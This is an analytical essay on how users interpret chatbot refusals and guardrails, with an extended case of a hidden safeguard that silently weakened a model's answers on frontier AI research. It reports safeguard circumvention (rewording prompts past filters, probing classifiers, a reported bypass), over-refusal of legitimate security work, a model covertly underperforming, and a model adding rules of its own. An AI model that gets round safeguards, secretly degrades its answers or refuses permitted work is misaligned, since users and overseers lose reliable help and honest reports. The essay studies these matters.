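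This distinction might protect trust in the chatbot but reduce trust in the company. Other users didn't separate the two. When one man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, the chatbot refused to give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He then worried about what "they" would do with his information, "because they don't seem to be on your side anymore".

Knowing why a chatbot refused didn't necessarily keep users from feeling let down. One user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot wouldn't help him in an online quarrel, because he had expected it to take his side. He felt this way even though he understood, roughly correctly, that it was "just the machine with safety protocols".

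The interviews are good evidence of how people can interpret a refusal, but not of how common each reaction is. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had received a refusal while seeking support, and most of the scenarios that participants rated came from online complaints. Even so, the refusals' average ratings were close to neutral, at 3.64 from users and 4.07 from professionals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

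Mistaken beliefs could also lead users to distrust the wrong party. Neumann and colleagues point out that users may attribute behaviour to a model's inherent characteristics when it comes from a particular choice in the system prompt. A developer's clumsy instruction could then damage the reputation of the company that made the model.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, in which participants all used the same chatbot but were told different things about its motives: that it was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had none. Although the chatbot was identical, people who believed it had a caring motive also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The study was not about refusals, however, and it concerned the chatbot's motives rather than the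 company's.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a related study of apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when considering who was responsible for a chatbot's error. The paper cites earlier work in which robots that accepted responsibility kept people's trust better than robots that blamed something else. It leaves open what would happen if a chatbot's apology blamed one of those three.

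No published experiment seems to have told people different things about which layer a guardrail is in and then measured their trust. The claim that beliefs about location affect trust is therefore an inference from interviews, complaints and experiments on related questions. It is plausible, but the cause could run the other way, with people who already distrust a company being quicker to blame its filters.

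The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show everyone the same refusal and randomly add a sentence attributing it to the model's training, the developer's instructions, a separate filter or nothing in particular. They would need to measure trust in the chatbot and in the company separately, because the interviews suggest that the two can differ. They would also need to control what people are told about the motive, since the word "filter" might otherwise lower trust only because it makes people think of censorship. Measuring behaviour would help too, because ratings can change when behaviour doesn't. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels on a flattering chatbot changed what people thought of it without reducing its effect on them.

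### When people understand a promise but doubt it

An accurate explanation of a guardrail helps only if the user believes it. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for privacy settings through a survey of 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each person rated four of nine controls, such as deleting a conversation or keeping it out of the model's training data, and explained their ratings.

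The researchers distinguish three problems. The first is friction, such as an extra login step that puts off somebody in distress. The second is a comprehension gap, where people don't understand what a control does. One participant thought that "local-only processing", which keeps the computation on the user's own device, was a way to continue a conversation on another device. The third is an assurance gap, where people understand the promise but can't check whether the company keeps it. Deletion was among the best-rated controls on every measure, yet participants still wondered whether the company really erased anything. Overall, 121 people (34.2%) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 59 (16.7%) had concluded that no control could really protect them. Forty people wanted to be more open because of the controls but also doubted that the controls would protect them.

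A control can also draw attention to a risk. Participants rated the training opt-out lowest on perceived protection, with odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for deleting a conversation. Some participants hadn't considered that a company might train on their conversations until they read about the option to prevent it.

The same could happen with guardrails. If a company announces that a classifier reads every message only to detect dangerous requests, a user may understand the announcement and still suspect that the classifier does more. The comparison is limited because participants were rating imaginary chatbots, and because guardrails usually take a choice away from the user rather than offer one, as privacy controls do. Still, it suggests that clearer wording alone won't restore trust among people who doubt that the company is telling the truth.

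### Black box gaslighting

That doubt grows when a company denies something users believe they have seen. Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls one version of this "black box gaslighting". A platform's algorithms are opaque, so people assume the platform knows the truth about how the algorithms work. The platform can use that authority to make users doubt their own knowledge and make their criticism seem less credible.

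Cotter developed the idea from interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and from online posts about shadowbanning, in which a platform makes someone's posts less visible without telling them. The article's title echoes a 2020 denial by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, quoted in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*. EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning?* (2022) explains how such a denial can be technically true. Platforms usually deny shadowbanning in its original sense, from 2001, but most admit reducing the visibility of some posts. They have also attributed users' reports to glitches, unengaging content or chance.

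*The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies to hidden moderation the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people subject to power need to know which rules apply to them, so that they can follow the rules and challenge mistakes. For example, a student who has been told that no filter exists won't appeal against one.

However, the charge is easy to overuse. When a company correctly tells a user that two different answers came from chance and not a new policy, it also makes that user doubt what they observed. The charge is fair only if the denial is false or misleading and the company knows this or could easily find out. Secrecy alone doesn't justify the charge, because a company that says "We don't describe these checks" may frustrate users but isn't asking them to disbelieve their own experience. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge legitimate reasons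 to keep system prompts confidential, such as preventing people from getting around safety mechanisms.

By this standard, the charge against Anthropic over Claude's decline in 2025 is weak. The company denied throttling the model but confirmed that users had seen a real decline. Boris Cherny's first explanation of the problems with Claude Code in 2026 was incomplete, but he also asked for bug reports, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted people to stop trusting their observations. There is also no evidence that Anthropic already knew about the bug he left out.

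The complaints of August 2026 are harder for OpenAI to answer. Users said that a small model was writing answers under the label "GPT-5.6 Sol", though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If they were right, the label contradicted something they had correctly noticed, and OpenAI's staff didn't address it when they replied. That would come close to what Cotter describes, even if the label was wrong by accident.

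Unlike Instagram, a chatbot can itself deny that a guardrail exists. When Claude told a blogger that it had received no ethics reminder, it may have had no such text in its context by then. A false denial of that kind is a defect, and the company is at fault mainly if it knows about the problem and lets users rely on the answers. Neumann and colleagues report that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models never to reveal them. A model can follow that instruction by declining to answer. But if a company instructs its model to deny that any hidden rules exist, the charge of gaslighting is fair.

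## Rephrasing, self-censorship and leaving

People who misjudge where a guardrail is can waste a lot of time on a remedy that could never work. The nursing student who gets no answer about paracetamol could reword the question, drop it, try the same model elsewhere or open a rival chatbot, and each choice makes sense under a different theory of what went wrong.

| What the student suspects | Response that then seems sensible | How it can fail |
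|---|---|---|
| A list of banned words | Reword the question | The filter judges meaning, or reacted to something else in the conversation |
| Chance | Send the question again | A fixed rule caused the refusal |
| The account's history | Avoid anything borderline | The student gives up answers the chatbot would have provided |
| The app's system prompt | Use the model through the API | Refusal training still applies, and classifiers may too |
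| The model's training | Change to another model | The new model, or a filter around it, blocks the same question |

There are documented cases of people reasoning in most of these ways, but nobody has counted how many users do.

### Rewording and repeating

Sora users who thought it used a keyword filter swapped advice on rewording requests. *User Negotiations*, the study of their comments, found that they treated the restrictions as "puzzles to be solved". An artist in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, asked DALL-E 3 for a Gustave Moreau painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx, and sent the same prompt three times because the moderation system rejected her first two attempts. Repeating a prompt unchanged makes more sense if refusals are partly random.

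Certain words make refusals more likely, but a list of those words is a poor guide to what a model will refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

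These percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words, and that those prompts account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. A student who removed every suspicious word would therefore have avoided only a small share of the refusals. The researchers also tried to predict refusals from features of the prompts, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the listed words and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, while those based on a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.827.

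An innocent person naturally responds by explaining who they are, which assumes that the guardrail takes intentions into account. In this sample, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being authorised or on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The difference may arise because people mention their authorisation mainly when a task is sensitive. The researchers partly addressed this by removing the claim from prompts, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting the prompts that the models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try unchanged.

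Rewording a message can't help if something else is triggering the block. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an anonymous guide for users, argues that one block affected the whole session during a wave of false positives in June 2026, so even "hi" failed. The guide tells readers to stop asking what they said wrong and find out "where the state lives". This is a user's theory, but it fits Anthropic's warning to developers that messages will keep failing while a refused turn remains in the conversation.

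### Caution about the account

Some Reddit users in the study by Gao and colleagues suspected that a chatbot became stricter with people who had broken its rules before. This is partly true of Claude. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove these filters after a period with few or no violations.

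Someone who fears losing an account also has some reason to be careful. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. But it also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so the total is a poor guide to how often people lose accounts for asking an awkward question.

Caution is hard to study because it produces no refusals to count. If the student decides not to ask about overdoses, the company has no record of a blocked request and the student never finds out whether the chatbot would have answered. But a user who keeps retrying a harmless request could end up with a stricter filter if false positives count as violations.

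### Changing tools and models

People who are wrong about what is blocking their requests may abandon the wrong product. In April 2026, when SC Media reported a surge of false positives with Claude Opus 4.7, a programmer filed a bug report with Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. The programmer wrote that Anthropic's usage policy was blocking every request, making Cursor unusable. Cursor replied that the error came "straight from Anthropic content moderation" and suggested changing models (*Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*). Switching to another editor with the same model would probably not have helped.

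A developer of digital board games located a guardrail more accurately. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Constantin (2026) describes a complaint by the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who adapts wargames for clients who own copies. The owner blamed "a server-side instruction" that had appeared around 27 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that an Anthropic employee then confirmed the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 to steer it away from recreating someone else's game.

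Testing the theory may have made the problem worse. The owner reported that Claude kept working on the games after the rule arrived, and began refusing only when asked to check whether the rule affected them. The refusals continued in new sessions on the same code. Another user suggested that the project's saved memory or change history now contained the refusal, and the owner planned to clear it. If so, the system prompt started the refusals, but the project's own files kept them going.

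In November, some users who thought Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work switched to other models. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that the developer Pietro Schirano built a tool called DoNotSabotage to send such work elsewhere. Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, said the company did not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research skills during training. If that explains what Schirano saw, switching models made sense, because rewording a request won't restore a skill the model lacks.

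Arbus explained some of the other reports differently. He wrote that during long tasks, Claude can become too attached to rules it made for itself, and that users can ask it to review and remove them. The users in those reports may not have needed another model. Schirano had also noted that Claude would admit to "a mistake", but Breunig (2026) rightly argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

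### Leaving a companion app

People in a romantic relationship with a chatbot have more to lose by changing models. The most systematic evidence about them is in *Technically Love*, by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi. The researchers downloaded the full histories of Reddit forums about AI companions. After basic cleaning, they had about 1.2 million posts, and several rounds of automatic filtering reduced these to 3,383 in which the author appeared to describe their own relationship with an AI. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three reviewers named each group after reading a sample of its posts. Dropping one incoherent group left 3,292 posts by 2,817 people, written between July 2017 and August 2025.

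About 31% of the posts were mainly about technical problems, and 26% were mainly about how companies governed their apps, including filters on erotic role-play. Only 6% were mainly about a happy relationship. The odds that a post was about governance rose by about 36% a year, while the odds that it was about a happy relationship fell by about 30%.

Users often blamed shorter replies or a colder partner on a model update or tighter censorship. Some described the change as a rejection or a shift in the partner's personality. A few suggested that human moderators were influencing the replies in real time. Others asked whether a paid subscription would bring back what they had lost, which makes sense if the filter applies only to the free version, but those who paid were regularly disappointed.

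Several people left a particular app because they couldn't understand its rules or reach its staff, but they didn't give up AI companions, and few users thought unclear rules were reason enough to do so. Users recommended alternatives to one another, mostly because the moderation there was looser. Even people who thought the relationship was harming them hesitated to delete their bot. A user who believes a filter is suppressing the partner's real personality has more reason to stay than one who thinks an update has replaced the partner, because the company might remove the filter.

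The study can't show how many people left, or whether their theories were right. Nine in ten authors posted only once, so the researchers couldn't follow individuals from a complaint to a departure. Five forums, all about Replika or Character.AI, supplied 93.6% of the posts. The first forum in the sample was about Replika and others joined later, so some of the rise in complaints about governance could reflect the arrival of new communities. The filtering may also have favoured posts about problems, because the researchers derived their search patterns from posts selected partly by phrases such as "deleted my Replika" and "bug ruined our chats".

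### A blocked security fix and the official route

A more drastic option is to switch to an open-weight model, which people can run without the original company's classifiers or system prompt. In ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a service. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The engineer switched to open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

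The engineer knew about Anthropic's official route for such cases but objected to waiting several days, handing over an identity document, and losing any exemption from data retention. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page describes three levels of access for people on paid plans.

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals and organisations can apply.
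- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems to test their security, and is for organisations only.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

Individual applicants need government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, whereas an October version of its page gave a target of seven business days for all applications. The objection about data is partly right, because Anthropic requires data retention to monitor for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption.

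Anthropic says people shouldn't need the programme to review code or patch known problems. The one-line fix sounds like that kind of work, so the block may well have been a false positive. But Anthropic lists proving that a flaw can be exploited among the tasks that may require verification, and the blog post doesn't make clear which step triggered the safeguard.

Verification is a more promising way to establish good intentions than typing "I'm authorised" into a chat, because the company checks the claim outside the conversation. It mainly affects the classifier layer, since the October page promised "reduced blocking classifiers". Anthropic warns that the model may still refuse approved users and that classifiers may still block them by mistake. Some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level. The programme also covers only security work. The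 wargame developer asked for a similar way to verify professionals, but Anthropic's support bot replied that the rule on games had no exceptions.

### Whether a correct theory helps people get around guardrails

An innocent user avoiding a false positive and a person seeking harmful help may behave the same way. Both reword requests, retry and change models. In the security competition, defenders needed the same vocabulary as attackers. The difference is the purpose of the request, which a company often can't observe.

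Several of the Sora users wanted to make videos of well-known cartoon characters. Those requests weren't dangerous, but blocking them wasn't necessarily a mistake. Commenters on the same platform also told each other not to use celebrities' faces without consent, so people who work around one rule don't necessarily reject the others.

Knowing which layer is responsible could save time for anyone trying to get past it, whatever their purpose. Anthropic warned, in a statement Willison reproduces, that "visible safeguards can be probed". But people can know that a classifier exists without knowing what it will miss. They can also get past a safeguard with a wrong theory of how it works, as the users who believed in word lists may have done.

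An experiment in *Moderator* (2024) suggests how hard it can be to get past an image filter without knowing its rules. The researchers paid people to try to produce forbidden pictures and offered a bonus for success. 65% failed to produce one within 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as they did without the filter. The researchers told none of the participants the rules, so the experiment can't show how much an accurate theory of them would have helped.

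The engineer with the blocked security fix argued that criminals use models without safeguards. Campbell and colleagues make a similar point about attackers and defenders. To the extent they are right, an accurate theory of Claude's guardrails would do little for a determined attacker, but it could still help someone who lacks the skill or patience to set up another model.

### Why success stories mislead

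Forums make rewording look more effective than it probably is. One Sora user claimed that a trick "works every time", but people whose requests fail have less to share. The Sora study collected comments only from videos with at least ten comments, and a blocked request produces no video to comment on.

A reworded request may also get a reply that looks like a success but doesn't answer it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that, instead of openly refusing, summarise the requested material in neutral language, point to other sources or remove the problematic parts. Removing parts was most common in GPT-5's responses.

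When a chatbot keeps repeating an open refusal, the result is what *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) calls an "interactional dead end", in which the user either escalates or stops. Companies can count the conversations that end this way, but they can't tell from their logs whether the person found the answer elsewhere, gave up or decided never to ask again.

Researchers have not measured how often legitimate users get a useful answer by rewording, how many censor themselves, or whether people with accurate theories of where a guardrail is do better than people with mistaken ones. They could study the last question safely with harmless requests that a known guardrail wrongly blocks. They would tell some participants where the guardrail is, give others a false location and tell the rest nothing. They would then count correct and complete answers, not just replies that aren't refusals,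 and record who gave up and after how many attempts.

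## Claude Fable 5 and the safeguard users could not see

People who reword a request or change models know that they didn't get what they asked for. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 with one guardrail designed to keep users from knowing this. With the others, users saw a notice whenever the guardrail switched models. The hidden guardrail lasted less than two days, but people's reactions to the two kinds are unusually easy to compare because both were in the same product in the same week.

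### Visible and hidden safeguards in one model

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, but it has more safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that the classifiers looked for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier flagged a request in the app, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Interconnects quotes the post's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

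A fourth subject, "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models), appeared only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. Anthropic's examples were the software for a model's first stage of training, the systems that spread training across many chips, and chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests itself, but less effectively and without any visible sign to the user.

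Anthropic named three ways the safeguard could work. It could alter the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. It could apply a steering vector to the model's internal activity. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights that can be added to a model without retraining the rest. Something, presumably a classifier, also had to recognise the requests first, so the safeguard could involve several layers at once. The passage didn't specify which method Anthropic would use for which request.

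Weakening a model without breaking it seems to have been difficult. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which looked enough like distress that the company tracked them as a possible welfare problem. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it released.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be large. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. If they together sent 3% of all traffic, it would have weakened the responses to 1%.

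| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier model development, 9 June | Frontier model development, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers in the app | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, less effectively | Opus 4.8 |
| Notice to the user | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's estimate of how much it affects | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic | No new figure |
| Where Anthropic first described it | Launch post and system card | System card only | Public statement, then revised system card |

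Anthropic said the restriction was mainly meant to avoid the risk of speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical barrier would also stop the companies most willing to ignore those terms.

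### Users found it in a document

People learned about the hidden safeguard by reading about it. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's system card, one reader quoted the passage describing it 52 minutes after somebody posted the link. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began on social media within hours of the release. None of the critics Goldman quotes gave an example of an answer the safeguard had weakened, and it is hard to see how they could have identified one.

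Some later accounts misdescribed how the safeguard worked. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers "noted something odd" and found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* also describes the original safeguard as an invisible redirection to a less capable model. But Anthropic had written, in the passage that caused the outcry, that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Both publications were right that Anthropic had hidden a guardrail but wrong about which layer it was in.

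The mistake matters in practice because someone who suspected secret rerouting might run a test to identify which model was answering. Fable 5 would probably have passed, since it was still writing the answers. An added instruction might have raised the token count that the API reported, but a steering vector would not have.

The quality of an answer is not a reliable clue either. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, one user describes asking for help with possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper and being switched to Opus 4.8. This happened after Anthropic had made the safeguard visible. Opus 4.8's work was so good that the user would not have noticed the switch without being told.

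The LessWrong post calls the launch announcement misleading. Anthropic had listed "the areas covered by the classifiers" and promised to inform users of every fallback, so readers could reasonably conclude that the list was complete and that no safeguard would operate without users knowing. The promise was literally true because the hidden safeguard didn't involve a fallback.

Anthropic did disclose the safeguard, and commenters on the post speculated about why. One thought Anthropic could easily have kept it quiet, and guessed that the company wanted to encourage rival labs to restrict their own models in the same way. Another thought that secrecy would have alienated some of Anthropic's researchers, and that a leak would have done far more damage than disclosure. Nothing Anthropic has published settles which explanation, if either, is right.

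### What the critics objected to

The LessWrong post separates two complaints that people on social media had mixed together. The first was that Anthropic had withheld its best model from people who do AI research, and the second was that it had done so secretly.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, objected mostly to the secrecy. Lambert found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent, and accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose them, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a fallback for AI research too, and concluded that the hidden measure had more to do with protecting the company's lead than with safety. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow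 down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and thought the justification sounded rather like science fiction.

Other critics focused more on who would benefit. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, quoted by Goldman, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its top model for its own frontier research while holding others back. He said the technology would therefore advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Ball calling the approach "shockingly hostile".

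Some critics also assumed that the safeguard covered more than Anthropic had described. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. The system card named a narrower target, and most biology requests would have set off a visible fallback anyway. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in AI safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that this made them reluctant to use Fable. Many of them train or modify language models, which resembles the work Anthropic wanted to limit.

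The same post argues that secrecy removes the usual check on false positives. Users can complain about a refusal they can see, and according to the post, such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. Users can't report a mistake if they don't know which requests a hidden safeguard has affected. Anthropic could also widen the safeguard later, and users would notice at most that the model seemed a little worse.

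### Why Anthropic had hidden it, and what changed

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* includes the full statement from ClaudeDevs, the company's X account for developers. From that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

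The statement also explained why Anthropic had originally made the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic wrote that it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning makes technical sense. If a notice appears after every blocked attempt, a person or program can repeatedly edit and resend a forbidden request, keeping the edits that help and discarding the others. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from UK AISI that defeated Anthropic's classifiers in this way. A slightly worse answer is much harder to use as feedback, because it could also be an ordinary mistake. A company can protect a visible classifier by making it also block harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, so that a request that gets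 just past the boundary is still likely to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and a wider margin blocks more innocent users.

This makes it puzzling that Anthropic didn't hide its other safeguards too. The LessWrong author notes that Fable could have pretended to search for security flaws and returned only the obvious ones. Anthropic didn't answer this directly. The reason may be that its cybersecurity classifiers could already withstand probing. The company says it doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch.

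It is also unclear how well secrecy would have worked against a determined rival, because Anthropic withdrew the safeguard so soon. One commenter predicted that Chinese companies would learn to recognise weakened answers within hours and treat them as refusals. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model's full-strength answers.

Anthropic warned that the change would make the safeguard easier to work around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives while the company improved the classifiers. It didn't publish a new estimate of how many requests this would affect. The revised system card states only that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research", and Fortune (2026) quotes a similar assurance about coding and machine-learning work. The 0.03% figure described a different mechanism, so it doesn't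 apply to the visible version, which probably affects more requests. The original claim of very few false positives is impossible to check because the affected users were never told.

### Complaints about the safeguards people could see

People also complained about the visible classifiers, but in much more specific terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the release triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, but that the question worked normally by the time the article appeared. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, though one successful retry doesn't prove it. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

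The notices let people share false positives like these. Their reports described a request and what happened to it, so other users could try the same thing and Anthropic could investigate. Anthropic asked people to report mistakes by clicking thumbs-down on the fallback, using a feedback command in Claude Code or filing an appeal. People who complained about the hidden safeguard instead objected on principle, or to what it might do to somebody's work.

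A notice tells users that a safeguard has intervened, but they may still have to guess what triggered it. One LessWrong commenter was discussing how to build a tool for classifying software bugs when Fable's safeguards flagged the conversation as a cybersecurity violation. The commenter opened a new chat, explained what had happened and got help from Fable. The commenter wondered, "Did the classifier notice my frustration?" A simpler explanation is that the new chat contained different text, and a small difference can change the result when a classifier's score is near its threshold.

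The notices did not make people accept the limits either. The same commenter found the rejection jarring and "kind of offensive". When Anthropic announced that AI research requests would now fall back openly, one person replied, "If I wanted an answer from Opus, I’d ask OPUS", and complained about having to stop the answer, switch back and try again. Another wrote that Claude Code's safeguards had blocked a security review that the program itself had suggested.

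Some people thought the new arrangement was reasonable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the hidden version a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including competitive ones, not to help others build frontier models. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

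People's expectations probably influenced their reactions. AI researchers were used to having the latest model for their work, so a switch to Opus felt like a loss. A LessWrong commenter suggested that if Anthropic had presented Fable as early, limited access to Mythos, people might have been pleased to get it at all.

The reversal didn't fully repair trust either. Lambert praised Anthropic for acting quickly but added that the change "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". One reply to Anthropic's announcement was blunter: "Trust is earned and you burned it to the ground mate." These reactions come from people who follow the company closely enough to answer its posts, and most of Fable's users may never have heard of the affair.

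### Evaluations and bad answers

A hidden safeguard can distort an outside evaluation without the evaluator knowing. Suppose Fable solves 80% of programming tasks at full strength and 50% when weakened. If 30 tasks in a 100-task test trigger the safeguard, the expected score is 71%. The evaluator could not distinguish this from a model that solves 71% of everything. The error would also be largest on AI research, the skill that people worried about rapid AI progress most want to measure.

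When a fallback is visible, an evaluator can report how often it happened, and readers can then estimate its effect on the score, which they couldn't do from the score alone. Anthropic reported this for Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 coding tasks that it ran five times each. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but in 20.9% of Fable's trials a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If Fable matched Mythos's average in the other trials, the interrupted ones scored about 70%. That is below Opus 4.8's own average of 82.7%, perhaps because the flagged tasks were harder or because changing models midway lowered the score.

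Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions but in about a fifth of the Terminal-Bench trials, so an average rate can understate how often they affect a particular kind of work. Anthropic published no separate Fable score for another benchmark, ProgramBench, because its cybersecurity classifiers block the central task, reconstructing a program from its compiled form.

Independent evaluators adapted easily to the visible fallback. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the release, gives a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis for Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". Replying to Anthropic's announcement, X user Soroush Fadaeimanesh wrote that the silent version had made it impossible to know whether results were comparable, but that people could now filter them by which model had answered.

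The hidden safeguard was less of a problem for outside groups that test models for Anthropic before release, because the company can give them versions without some safeguards. The evaluation group METR, for example, tested Mythos 5's ability to do AI research. Academics and companies that tested the public product did not have this access.

Ordinary users had a related problem, since any poor answer might now be deliberate. How likely this is depends on the kind of work they do. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 10% of the time normally and 80% of the time when weakened (both figures are invented). If the safeguard affects 0.03% of a user's requests, only about one in 400 of their bad answers is due to it. If it affects 30% of their requests, as it could for a company that trains models, about 77% of their bad answers are due to it.

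Most people who blamed the safeguard for a bad answer would therefore have been wrong. But users had to know which group they were in to make this calculation, and Anthropic hadn't given them enough information to find out.

### New blocks after the reversal

Fable's users had little time with the visible version of the safeguard. On Friday 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

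Anthropic argued that the method had exposed nothing unusual, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic considered the unrestricted model too dangerous to release, so Fable could also be dangerous if its safeguards were easy to bypass.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

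A programmer who ran into more blocks in July could easily have blamed the wrong change. In June, Anthropic had warned that making the AI-development safeguard visible would cause more false positives, and that announcement had drawn most of the attention. The new cybersecurity classifier also caused more blocks. A developer using the API could tell the two apart by the category that accompanies a refusal, but someone who remembered only that "Anthropic made the filters stricter after the backlash" might have overlooked the classifier.

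Anthropic later made it easier to ask Fable about biology. Its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) concedes that the company intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to a weaker model. The nursing student's question about paracetamol is both educational and a toxicology question, so either model might answer it.

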